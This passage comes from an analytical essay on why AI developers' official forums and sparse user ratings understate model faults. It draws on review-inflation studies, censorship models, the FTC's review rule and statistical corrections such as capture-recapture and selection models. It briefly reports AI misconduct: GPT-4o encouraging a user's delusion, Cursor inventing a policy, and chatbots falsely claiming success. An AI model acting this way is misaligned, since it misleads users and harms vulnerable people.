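The researchers also trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more positive, but not nearly enough to explain the higher ratings. By this estimate, more than half of the rise over six years was inflation, and the true share would be larger if employers had also started to write more generously. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

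Employers seem to have inflated their ratings to avoid hurting freelancers. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire someone again, 28.4% gave that person at least four stars in public. After ten months, the website began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which rating. Private ratings immediately started to rise, although the tone of the written comments changed little. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the employers were still anonymous.

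Employers' kindness to freelancers can make ratings rise year after year. Once most freelancers have five stars, a three-star rating does more damage than it used to, so employers become more reluctant to give one. Three-star ratings then become even rarer and more damaging.

This process should be much weaker on an AI forum. Few users worry about hurting a large company's feelings, and Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate products instead of individuals. But users may keep quiet about a fault if they don't want the developer to act on it. Someone who relied on GPT-4o for companionship, for example, had a reason not to report that it had encouraged a delusion, since OpenAI might have restricted the model or withdrawn it sooner. This is a guess about motives that the marketplace studies don't test.

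### Reviews on a brand's own website

An AI developer's forum hosts judgments of the developer's own work, which makes it closer to a cosmetics company's review page for its own lipstick than to the reviews on a marketplace such as Airbnb. Airbnb's flats belong to other people, so if guests hate one, Airbnb can remove it and offer them another. An AI developer can't easily drop its main model when users complain.

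Researchers at Lehigh University and Seattle University compared reviews on such pages with reviews of the same products or people elsewhere. The table combines results from Lehigh Business's 2026 interview with one of the researchers, *Rebecca Wang on How Salience Shapes Judgement in Online Reviews*, and from Peterson's *Not All Online Reviews are Equal*.

| What people reviewed | Reviews collected by the owner | Reviews collected by someone else |
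|---|---|---|
| 70 Clinique beauty products | 4.35 stars on Clinique's website | 4.13 stars at the retailer Sephora |
| 124 doctors and other health workers | More four- and five-star ratings on their university's website | More negative and more varied ratings on Healthgrades |
| 2,482 products sold by the outdoor retailer REI | Higher ratings in reviews imported from the brands' websites | Lower ratings in reviews by REI's own customers |

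The reviews that owners collected were more positive in all three cases, but the comparison can't show that anyone suppressed criticism. Wang suggests that loyal customers may be more likely to buy from the brand's own website and review the product there. Some people may also feel uncomfortable criticising a company on its own pages, and brands may choose whom to ask for a review and which reviews to display. Sephora isn't neutral either, since it profits from selling Clinique products, although it can sell a disappointed customer another brand.

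Shoppers often fail to account for where reviews come from. In one set of experiments, people who saw reviews from a brand's own website were more likely to buy, but their opinion of the product fell when the researchers pointed out the source. But in tests by Baymard, a commercial research firm, 62% of participants wanted to see outside reviews before buying from a brand they didn't know. Shoppers may therefore trust familiar brands most, which would help a well-known AI company more than an obscure one.

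The direction of the bias doesn't carry over to AI forums as easily. Most people write on product forums because they need help, so even a forum whose owner removes many complaints can look more negative than an independent review site. To find out whether ownership matters, a researcher would have to compare the same kind of post in both places. If one in ten posts on the developer's forum and one in ten reviews elsewhere described a fault, the developer could still have deleted many complaints.

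### What silence means if a company can hide bad news

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain fault. If it does, there is an 80% chance that someone will post about it this month. The month passes and the reader sees no such post. If the developer removes nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 17%. But if there is a 90% chance that the developer would have hidden any such post, seeing no post is almost as likely with the fault as without it, and the chance falls only to about 48%.

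A reader who knows how often the developer hides posts will have the right level of confidence in the model, while one who thinks it hides nothing will be far too confident. But even for the informed reader, the hiding makes a month without visible complaints almost worthless as evidence.

Smirnov and Starkov (2022), in *Bad News Turned Good*, study markets in which sellers can censor reviews and only some customers realise this. A bad review can then improve an informed customer's opinion of the product. Suppose a good product attracts 10 complaints and its seller leaves up half of them, while a bad product attracts 30 and its seller leaves up a tenth. Readers then find five complaints about the good product and three about the bad one. A customer who knew how each seller censored reviews would take a visible complaint as a mildly good sign, while a naive customer would choose the worse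 product. Outsiders rarely know enough about how an AI developer moderates its forum to make this adjustment.

Censorship can also affect how good the product is. *Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) models a firm whose product is either good or bad, and only bad products produce bad news. The firm earns up to 1 a year, depending on how likely customers think the product is to be good. The firm can spend *c* a year on quality and, while the product is bad, another *k* a year to hide all the bad news. On average *λ* times a year, the product's quality changes. It becomes good if the firm is investing fully in quality at that moment and bad if the firm isn't investing at all.

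If hiding bad news is cheap, investing in quality stops being worthwhile. A bad product costs the firm at most *k* a year more than a good one, because it can always pay *k* to hide the news. A firm that discounts future income at a rate *r* therefore values having a good product at no more than *k*/(*r* + *λ*). Investment produces a good product *λ* times a year on average, so it is worth at most *λk*/(*r* + *λ*) a year. That covers the cost of investment only if

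*k* ≥ *c*(1 + *r*/*λ*)

If *c* is 0.5, *r* is 0.1 and *λ* is 1, the firm invests only if hiding bad news costs at least 0.55 a year. If hiding it costs only 0.3, investment is worth no more than about 0.27 a year, which is less than the 0.5 it costs, so the firm never invests. Customers in the model understand this and stop trusting the product, which leaves the firm worse off for being able to hide bad news cheaply.

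If hiding bad news costs more than this threshold, the firm may instead keep quality high to avoid paying for censorship. Hauser finds that costly censorship can even work better than making censorship impossible, because a new firm that can't hide its first failures may lose so much trust that improving is never worthwhile.

A developer can easily delete a post about a fault from its own forum, but it would find it very hard to hide that fault from Reddit, X and the press. The model's bleak result therefore applies mainly to faults that would not become known anywhere else. These might include a pattern of wrongful bans that users can contest only in private, but not a bug that crashes an app for thousands of people.

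Bad news in Hauser's model is always true, whereas forum complaints are often mistaken. Sun (2024), in *A dynamic model of censorship*, considers both accurate and misleading bad news. An evaluator decides whether to fire someone who can hide bad news about their project, at some loss to themselves. If bad news proves incompetence, hiding it harms the evaluator and any competent person under evaluation. If bad news is sometimes misleading, hiding it may benefit everyone, for instance by preventing a competent person from being fired over a false alarm.

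The person could be a product manager at an AI company, and the evaluator someone responsible for safety. Sun's *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (2019), an earlier version of the work, found that when bad news is conclusive, the person always hides it if their reputation is good enough, but only sometimes or never if their reputation is poor. If product managers behaved this way, a safety team would hear least about faults in the products it trusted most. But Sun's result is theoretical and doesn't show how often product managers hide reports.

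### Can a developer mislead its own safety team?

The firm in Hauser's model always knows how good its product is, so censorship misleads only its customers. An AI developer may not know about a fault until users report it. One could argue that its control of the forum will therefore mislead the developer itself:

1. The developer controls the record of complaints.
2. It gains from hiding faults, so it will remove some true reports.
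3. Its safety staff rely on that record.
4. Nothing independent corrects the record.
5. Its safety staff will therefore think the model is safer than it is.

A developer can remove complaints from its own forum, but usually not from Reddit, X or Hacker News, where users can also post. It may also leave much of its forum's moderation to volunteers, who don't earn anything by removing complaints. But the volunteers still enforce the developer's rules, which can require them to remove true reports whatever their intentions.

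A developer can lose more from hiding a fault than from admitting it, which counts against the second premise. Microsoft's filter on the word "Microslop" drew far more attention to the nickname than a few posts on Discord would have. An unrepaired fault may also drive customers away or lead to a lawsuit. These risks matter less if the fault is hard to notice or if the people it harms are not customers.

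A stronger objection is that a company's staff don't all want the same thing. The marketing department may want a forum that makes the product look good, but an engineer who has to fix a bug wants an accurate report with steps to reproduce it. When users complained about Claude Code and Codex, engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI investigated. A company can hide a post from the public and still send it to its engineers, so wanting good publicity doesn't by itself give the company a reason to deceive its own staff.

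This objection defeats the simple version of the argument, which treats the company as one person who wants to believe good news. But engineers may still not get the reports they want, because someone has to forward removed posts to them. The staff who decide whether to release a product may also have different interests from the staff who look for its faults. For instance, OpenAI knew its testers had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but gave more weight to users' approval.

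The third premise leaves out other evidence available to safety staff. They can run tests, search usage logs and read reports that users send through the product, none of which depends on a forum moderator. If they use all three, deleting public posts may do little harm. But these sources can fail at the same time, as they partly did at Anthropic in 2025, and public posts then matter more.

The fourth premise is false for faults that attract wide attention. Cursor's invented policy, for example, became widely known even though moderators removed the customer's Reddit post. Independent communities can correct a developer's forum in such cases if someone at the developer reads them. They are much less likely to do so for faults that affect few people or that users are embarrassed to discuss. An independent subreddit may have the same gaps as the official forum, because similar people write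 on both.

The conclusion therefore doesn't follow for every developer or every fault. It is most plausible when tests and logs miss a fault, users seldom discuss it elsewhere, and moderators remove posts about it without telling anyone responsible for safety. This can happen even at an honest company. For outsiders who read only the official forum, a similar conclusion needs much weaker assumptions, because they never see the removed posts.

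### Fashion Nova and the FTC's review rule

In the United States, a company that hides criticism of its own products can break the law if it misleads shoppers about what it has hidden. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over hidden negative reviews against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova. CBS News' *Fashion Nova blocked negative customer reviews, FTC says* reports the FTC's allegation that the retailer used an outside company's system that automatically posted four- and five-star reviews but held lower-rated ones until Fashion Nova approved them. It allegedly approved none of the lower-rated reviews from late 2015 to November 2019.

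The FTC alleged that Fashion Nova had suppressed some reviews and presented the rest as the views of everyone who submitted one. The company agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle the case, and the final order (FTC, 2022) bars it from suppressing customer reviews of its products. Shoppers could not have detected the suppression by reading the website, since every review there could have been genuine.

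In August 2024 the FTC published a rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) includes the full text. Two of its provisions concern companies that control what people read about their own products:

- A company may not falsely present a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. This provision does not cover consumer reviews.
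- A company may not claim or imply that the consumer reviews on its website represent most or all of those it received if it has hidden some because of their low ratings or negative sentiment.

The first provision would bar an AI developer from secretly running a supposedly independent safety ranking that recommended its own model. An official forum would not normally break this provision, because its ownership is obvious and it doesn't claim to offer independent expert reviews.

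The second provision forbids a business that suppresses reviews for being negative to misrepresent the remaining ones as most or all of those submitted. A website that openly displayed only its favourite reviews would not break this provision, although it might break other laws. Lawyers sometimes describe the provision too broadly. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) says the rule forbids businesses to suppress reviews for being negative.

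Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation of the FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule, but consumers cannot sue under it. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes this as the first public enforcement of the rule, though the letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken it. The example of misconduct in the FTC's template letter is paying employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family, not hiding complaints. The law firm KJK, in *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (August 2026), interprets the letters as a sign that the FTC intends to enforce the rule more actively.

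### Does the rule cover a support forum?

The rule defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation of a product, service or business on a website "dedicated in whole or in part to receiving and displaying such evaluations". A forum with a feedback category might fit this definition, since the website only has to be partly dedicated to evaluations. A post that calls a new model worse than the old one is an evaluation, but a request for help with an error message probably isn't, and many posts combine the two.

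FTC staff have addressed a similar case, the section of a shop's website where people ask and answer questions about a product. They say the rule does not cover answers from people who had no incentive to write them and no other connection to the company, because such posts "are not testimonials". That explanation mentions only testimonials, so it doesn't settle whether a complaint on a support forum could count as a review.

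Even if the provision on hidden reviews could apply, a developer would break it only by misleading people about what was missing. OpenAI openly reserves the right to remove any content, so it is hard to argue that it presents its forum as a complete record. A developer that advertised its forum as "everything our users tell us" would face more legal risk.

The developer's reason for removing a post also matters. The rule allows a company to withhold reviews for reasons such as abusive language, other people's personal information, or a reasonable belief that a review is fake, as long as it applies the same criteria to positive and negative reviews. A ban on duplicate posts could qualify if moderators also merged repeated praise. The rule's example for irrelevant reviews covers only those wholly unrelated to the products or services offered, so it is narrower than many forum rules. A complaint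 about ChatGPT on OpenAI's developer forum may be in the wrong place, but it is still about an OpenAI product. To remove it, OpenAI would have to rely on the general exception for equally applied criteria and show that it treated misplaced praise the same way.

Microsoft's filter on the word "Microslop" is a harder case. A regulator might call it suppression based on negative sentiment, while Microsoft could answer that it was trying to stop spam. A violation would also require a false claim that the visible messages represented most or all of those submitted.

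Most support forums therefore probably fall outside the rule's ban on misleading displays, either because their posts aren't consumer reviews or because the owner doesn't claim that the record is complete. The FTC could still use its general power over deceptive practices, as it did against Fashion Nova before the rule existed. A developer worried about either could add a notice saying that moderators remove some complaints. Readers would then know not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that there are no problems, but neither they nor the safety team would see the missing reports.

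## Measuring and correcting the bias with statistics

Readers who know that moderators remove some complaints still don't know how many are missing or what they were about. To find out, a researcher needs a second source that is missing different reports. Developers can use their own logs, and outsiders can use complaints people made elsewhere. With two sources, a researcher can often measure how badly a forum misrepresents a problem. Correcting the forum's figures is harder, because it requires estimating how likely people with each kind of experience were to post.

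### Comparing a forum with usage logs

Without relying on complaints, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health crisis. The table gives the estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the minimum given in Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

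| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The message figure for suicide includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

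To compare a forum with these estimates, a monitor would count the people who described the same experience on the forum in the same week. If 56 people wrote about having psychosis or mania while using ChatGPT, about one in 10,000 of those affected would have posted. The monitor should use the estimated share of users rather than the share of messages, because it is counting people. For psychosis or mania, the share of messages is seven times smaller.

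Repeating the comparison for several faults shows which ones users underreport most on the forum. For example, logs might show that 50,000 users had a crash and 200,000 received a false claim of success, while 600 people posted about the crash and 180 about the false claim. The forum would make crashes look more than three times as common as false claims, although they were only a quarter as common.

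The two sources have to measure the same thing, though. A user who shows signs of psychosis has not necessarily received a bad answer. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesired responses in these sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but its announcement doesn't say how common such responses are in ordinary use, so readers can't calculate how many people received them. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was undesired only 71% to 77% of the time.

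Rare problems are also hard to count. Among 20,000 randomly chosen users, about 14 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but chance alone could make it 7 or 21. A developer therefore needs software to search far more conversations, and the software makes mistakes. Suppose it checks a million users, of whom 700 show such signs. If it detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 630 real cases and about 999 false ones. The developer would then put the rate at 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

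A developer that knows both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives 0.07% in the example. But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.12% and the developer still assumes 0.1%, the result is 0.09%, almost a third too high. OpenAI gives neither error rate in its announcement and warns that small differences in measurement could change the estimates significantly.

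Sharma and colleagues published more about their errors. Before grading Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, they used a cheaper model to discard those that looked irrelevant. In their checks, this model kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk. The screening alone would make the published rates roughly a tenth too low, but mistakes in the later grading could have raised them.

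### Complaints that the developer doesn't moderate

Outsiders seldom have access to logs, but they can sometimes read complaints sent to regulators. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, requested complaints about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from the FTC under freedom of information law. The FTC had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them.

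Many people said that they had struggled to cancel a subscription or that the company had cut their usage limits. Others objected to Grok's content filters. Some complaints alleged racial bias, and one alleged that Grok had produced unrequested pictures of a child being harmed and of the user without clothes. Gizmodo could not verify the individual complaints.

The last allegation shows why an outside source is useful. A forum moderator would have to remove such pictures, and might remove the whole post, so not finding them on an official forum would be weak evidence that Grok never made them. Gizmodo had also obtained ChatGPT users' complaints to the FTC about their mental health, another subject that people may not want to discuss on a developer's forum.

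A researcher could sort both sets of complaints into the same categories and look for categories missing from the forum. For example, 8 of the 153 FTC complaints might describe disturbing images, while none of 300 forum complaints do. If such complaints were equally common in both places, all eight would appear in the FTC set by chance less than once in 5,000 times. But this test can't show whether moderators delete such reports or users prefer to send them to a regulator.

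The FTC's complaints are not a fair sample of Grok users' experiences either. People tend to write to a consumer protection agency about money, and some of the 873 complaints mention Grok only because the person had asked it whether someone else was a scammer. The two sources may also influence each other. A user from Minnesota told the FTC that after Grok began blocking their videos, they looked on Reddit and found the Grok subreddit full of people upset about the same thing.

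### Testing a forum on known faults

A developer can also take faults it has already confirmed and check how many of them users had described on the forum. This share is the forum's *recall*. The check of sight-loss cases against Britain's Yellow Card scheme measured recall in this way, and for ethambutol it was one in seven.

For example, a company might have confirmed 20 faults, 12 of which appeared in readable posts and another three only in posts that moderators had removed. The forum's recall would be 60% for outsiders and 75% for the developer. Outsiders would miss eight faults, three because of moderation and five because nobody had posted about them. With only 20 faults, the true figure for outsiders could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

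The average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 11 of the 20 faults were obvious, such as crashes, and posts described 10 of them. Posts then described only two of the nine faults that users could easily overlook. A safety team should expect most faults of this kind to be missing from the forum.

The result depends heavily on which known faults the test uses. If a company learned of most faults from its forum, the forum will seem to have caught most faults. The test is fairer if it uses only faults that engineers found through tests or logs, and counts only posts written before the company announced the fault. Even then, it leaves out faults that nobody has found.

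### Estimating how many incidents nobody has recorded

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Researchers have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in software. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and others introduced it to software inspection by treating the defects each inspector found as a catch.

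For an AI model, the two catches could be the incidents described on a forum and those in support tickets. Suppose the forum has 120 incidents, the tickets have 80, and 12 appear in both. The forum has recorded 12 of the 80 incidents in tickets, or 15%. If it has also recorded 15% of all incidents, the total is 120/0.15, or 800. In general,

total = incidents in list 1 × incidents in list 2 / incidents in both

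The two lists contain 188 different incidents (120 + 80 − 12), so the estimate implies that another 612 incidents are on neither list. The estimate is imprecise because only 12 incidents are on both lists. Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small numbers, gives a total of 753, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 410 to 1,100.

That margin accounts only for chance. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the method's main assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. This is almost certainly false on a forum, because someone who writes long posts is probably also more willing to contact support. The invented figures below produce exactly the same lists.

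| Who had the incident | All incidents | On the forum | In tickets | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal users | 200 | 60 | 30 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Total | 1,200 | 120 | 80 | 12 |

The formula still gives 800, but the true total is 1,200. Vocal users account for 9 of the 12 overlaps, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right totals, 200 and 1,000, so a developer could fix this error if it could identify its vocal users. It still could not estimate the number of incidents among people who never report anything. If those people had another 2,000 incidents, the last three columns would not change.

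Moderators can cause the opposite error by redirecting posters to support. Suppose there were only 440 incidents. Users reported 160 of them on the forum and 44 in support tickets, with 16 reported in both. Moderators then removed 40 of the posts and told the posters to contact support. Four of these users had already filed tickets, and the other 36 now did. This leaves 120 incidents on the forum, 80 in tickets and 12 in both, so the estimate is again 800, almost twice the true number.

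The estimate is too high only because moderators removed the redirected posts. If they had locked the posts but left them readable, the forum would have 160 incidents, 52 of which would also be in tickets, and the estimate would be about 246, which is far too low. A developer can avoid both errors by keeping removed posts in the forum list and leaving out tickets that began with a redirect, which gives an estimate of 160 × 44/16 = 440.

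Matching reports is also prone to error, since two people may describe one incident very differently. If the developer failed to recognise four of the 12 overlaps, the estimate would rise from 800 to 1,200. Reports of faults that never happened also inflate the estimate. If 30 of the 120 forum incidents were users' own mistakes and none of these appeared in tickets, the correct calculation would be 90 × 80/12, or 600.

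Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how much these problems matter by applying capture-recapture to logs of AI agents whose true number of actions was known. In simulations with exact matching, the 95% margin of error included the true number about 95% of the time in both settings tested. When Theodoro matched records by what the action had done, this fell to 89% in one setting and 40% in the other. In another test, some actions were harder for one log to detect and slightly more likely to be missing from the others. The margin then included the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so someone who saw only the estimates would not have known that anything was wrong.

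A second list that doesn't depend on users' willingness to complain would make the method much more reliable. If a developer found 80 incidents by checking a random sample of its logs, and users had reported 12 of them on the forum, it could reasonably conclude that the forum had captured about 15% of all incidents. It wouldn't matter that some users were more vocal than others, because every incident would be equally likely to be in the sample. Theodoro's test on a running system also shows the value of a different kind of source. Two logs often lost records at the same time. When Theodoro added a third source, which recorded what the agents had changed, the estimated range included the true number in 269 of 277 runs, compared with only 10 when using the two logs alone. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs because of problems with their data.

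Two lists of complaints can therefore give a rough idea of how much is missing, but a safety report should not give 800 as the number of incidents. If the developer has accounted for redirects, false reports and missed matches, the real number is probably higher than 800.

### What silence meant on eBay

A user's decision not to leave feedback may also be informative. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006; later version in *Management Science*, 2008) studied 51,062 rare coin auctions on eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other. Buyers left a rating in 68% of the auctions, and 99% of these ratings were positive. They wanted to know how many of the buyers who left no rating had also been satisfied.

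A simplified example shows how they could work this out. Suppose sellers rated 900 buyers, and each buyer was either satisfied or not.

| Seller's rating of the buyer | Sales | Buyer posted praise | Buyer posted a complaint | Buyer silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 800 | 576 | 8 | 216 |
| Negative | 100 | 32 | 6 | 62 |

Let *a* be the chance that a satisfied buyer posts and *b* the chance that a dissatisfied one does. If buyers are honest, 576/*a* of the buyers in the top row were satisfied and 8/*b* were not, and these must add up to 800. The bottom row gives a second equation:

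576/*a* + 8/*b* = 800

32/*a* + 6/*b* = 100

The only solution is *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1. So 760 of the 900 buyers, or 84%, were satisfied, but 98% of the posted ratings were positive because most of the unhappy buyers didn't post one.

Dellarocas and Wood's simplest model estimated that satisfied buyers posted feedback 82% of the time, very dissatisfied ones 41% and mildly dissatisfied ones less than 2%. But it wrongly assumed that traders ignored each other's ratings. A fuller model, which also used when each person posted, showed that buyers who had received a positive rating became much more likely to give one in return and less likely to report mild dissatisfaction. It estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied.

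The method needs ratings from both sides and an assumption that people either tell the truth or stay silent. Dellarocas and Wood proved that without such restrictions, the ratings fit more than one answer, however many levels the rating scale has. An AI model doesn't rate its users, so a developer would need to replace the seller's rating with something else, such as an automatic grade for each conversation. Even then, the equations would work only if equally satisfied users were equally likely to respond whatever the grade. This would not be true if the grader mostly flagged spectacular failures, which people are keener to report.

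*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) uses a simpler measure, "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by their total sales. In the paper's example, two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, so eBay shows 99% for both. The first made 120 sales and the second made 150, so their effective scores are 82.5% and 66%. The second score is lower because many more of that seller's customers left no rating.

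The average effective score across eBay was 64%. Nosko and Tadelis followed more than 900,000 new buyers and found that those who bought from a seller in the top quarter by this score were about four percentage points more likely to use eBay again within 180 days than those who bought from one in the bottom quarter. They then ran an experiment on a tenth of eBay's US traffic, moving sellers with high scores up the search results. Buyers in the experiment returned slightly more often (61.9% against 61.6%) and were no less likely to buy something during it. The effect was small, partly because the change in search results was also small, but it suggests that buyers' silence contained information about sellers' quality.

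An AI developer could similarly divide thumbs-up ratings by all conversations. But most eBay buyers left feedback, so silence was unusual, whereas AI users rate so few exchanges that the unrated ones can't all have been disappointing. If a developer moved the thumbs button, the effective score might fall by half without any change in the model. On a help forum, where people often post when something has gone wrong, silence may even suggest satisfaction, the opposite of what it meant on eBay. A developer would first have to check what silence means in its own channel, as Nosko and Tadelis did by looking at whether buyers came back.

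The developer would also have to keep the measure private. Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay not to display effective scores, because doing so would lead sellers to pester buyers who hadn't left a rating.

Biased ratings can still be good enough for ranking. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) estimated that after 25 transactions, eBay's ratings would identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. A developer might likewise learn which of two models users prefer without knowing how many are satisfied with either, as long as the same kinds of people rate both.

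### Weighting and selection models

A researcher who knows how likely each person was to post can easily correct the bias by weighting each post by 1 divided by its author's chance of posting, a method called inverse-probability weighting. In the example with 10 million users, those who encountered the fault posted at a rate of 1.09% and the others at 0.19%. Each affected poster therefore represents about 92 users, and each of the others about 524. Adding up the affected posters' weights gives the correct total of 100,000 affected users. But calculating the posting rates in the example required already knowing that total.

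Post-stratification needs only information that developers usually have. The researcher divides people into groups, calculates the rate of a problem in each group and averages the rates, weighted by the groups' true sizes. Conversation topic would be a natural way to group AI users. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A forum full of programmers would therefore make the problem look rarer than it is.

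Suppose 40% of users mainly write software and 1% of them encounter a certain fault, while 4% of other users do. The true rate across all users is 2.8%, but 90% of the people on the forum are programmers.

| Who posts | Forum's own figure | After weighting by topic | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected users post as often as others in their group | 1.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Affected users are five times as likely to post | 6.1% | 12.3% | 2.8% |

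Weighting by topic fully corrects the estimate in the first row, but in the second it doubles an estimate that was already too high. The surplus of programmers had made the fault look rarer, while affected users were more eager to post, which made it look more common. These two errors had partly cancelled out, and weighting removed only the first.

Statisticians describe the data in the second row as *missing not at random*, because whether someone reports an experience depends on how good or bad it was, even among people in the same group. Dividing people into finer groups helps only if the groups capture why people with good and bad experiences report at different rates. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the bias from the large vaccine surveys.

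A selection model tries to estimate the difference directly. In the version that the economist James Heckman published in 1979, one equation describes people's experiences and another describes whether they report them. The model allows unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. If everyone is otherwise alike, then

average among those who report = average among everyone + *rσλ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of people's experiences, and *r* is the correlation between how good an experience was and a person's tendency to report it. *λ* grows as fewer people report, and is about 2.4 if 2% do. At that rate, a correlation of only −0.3 would make the reported average about 0.7 standard deviations too low.

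To estimate *r* reliably, the researcher needs something that changes how many people respond without changing their experience. For example, a developer could show a larger feedback button to a random half of its users. If 2% of users with the small button responded and 50% of them were satisfied, while 10% of users with the large button responded and 70% of them were satisfied, then 75% of the extra respondents must have been satisfied. This suggests that reluctant respondents are happier than eager ones. But 90% of users with the large button still didn't respond. To estimate their opinions, the researcher has to assume that people's experiences and willingness to respond follow a bell curve, and the estimate may be badly wrong if they don't.

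### A test on simulated chatbot ratings

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco tested several corrections on simulated ratings of AI answers. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored other models' answers from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as good. They then used software to sort the questions by topic and dropped about half of the answers because they did not fit any topic. The remaining 10,232 answers covered 18 topics, and 62.5% of them counted as good.

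The researchers then hid the scores and simulated users who truthfully rated a small share of the answers. In each topic, a satisfied user had between a 2% and 12% chance of leaving a rating. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, by a factor that varied between topics up to a maximum the researchers chose.

The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true 62.5%, in percentage points. The fourth column gives the range for four models that had no prior information about how users respond.

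| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Plain average | Weighted by topic | Models without prior knowledge | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8–10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 13.0–26.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 22.2–33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 16.4–35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the errors in the detailed results start at 2.5 points. The abstract also states that every model without prior knowledge was off by 22 to 33 points, which is true only at a ratio of 10 to 1.

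The model in the last column started from the rough assumptions that satisfied users leave a rating about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to leave one. It made no strong assumption about how good the answers were. It did much better than the plain average when dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, but worse than no correction when they weren't, because it corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

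The assumptions also fitted this simulation unusually well. The simulated response rates of satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12%, averaging exactly 7%. A real developer would need another source for its assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest counting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and assuming that about half of all answers are good. Under that assumption, twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up would mean that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond.

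This shortcut relies on a guess about quality, which is what the developer wants to measure. If 83% of the answers were good, the same ratings would mean that dissatisfied users were almost ten times as likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the guess does little harm if 30% to 70% of answers are good, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. Yet their introduction describes a real product whose corrected score was 83%.

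The model with prior knowledge at least did not understate its uncertainty. In 50 simulations at a ratio of 10 to 1, its 95% interval always included the true figure but was typically 40 percentage points wide. A developer would learn, for instance, that between 38% and 78% of its answers were good. The most basic model gave intervals only six points wide, and none of them included the true figure.

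The developer also could not choose between these models by checking how well they fitted the ratings. The basic model fitted them almost as well as the model with prior knowledge, even though its estimate was wrong by 26 points.

### Why ratings alone can't give the answer

The basic model could fit the ratings and still be wrong because very different levels of quality can produce the same ratings. Suppose users had a million conversations and left 15,000 thumbs-up and 5,000 thumbs-down, so 75% of the ratings were positive. Each row below would produce exactly these counts.

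| Good conversations | Chance of a rating after a good conversation | Chance of a rating after a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 75% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.67% | 5% |

The developer knows the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but these two counts can't determine three unknowns: the share of conversations that were good, the chance that a user rates a good conversation, and the chance that a user rates a bad one. Without an assumption about the users who left no rating, the developer can conclude only that between 1.5% and 99.5% of conversations were good. Ten times as many conversations, with ten times as many ratings of each kind, would give the same range.

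The missing information has to come from outside the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend having people judge a small set of conversations and comparing the result with the model's estimate. If these conversations are a random sample from the logs, the comparison directly measures the size of the remaining bias. Meng's formula can't replace this check, because it needs the same outside information. A correction that worked last year may fail after a launch or a change of moderators, since either can change who responds.

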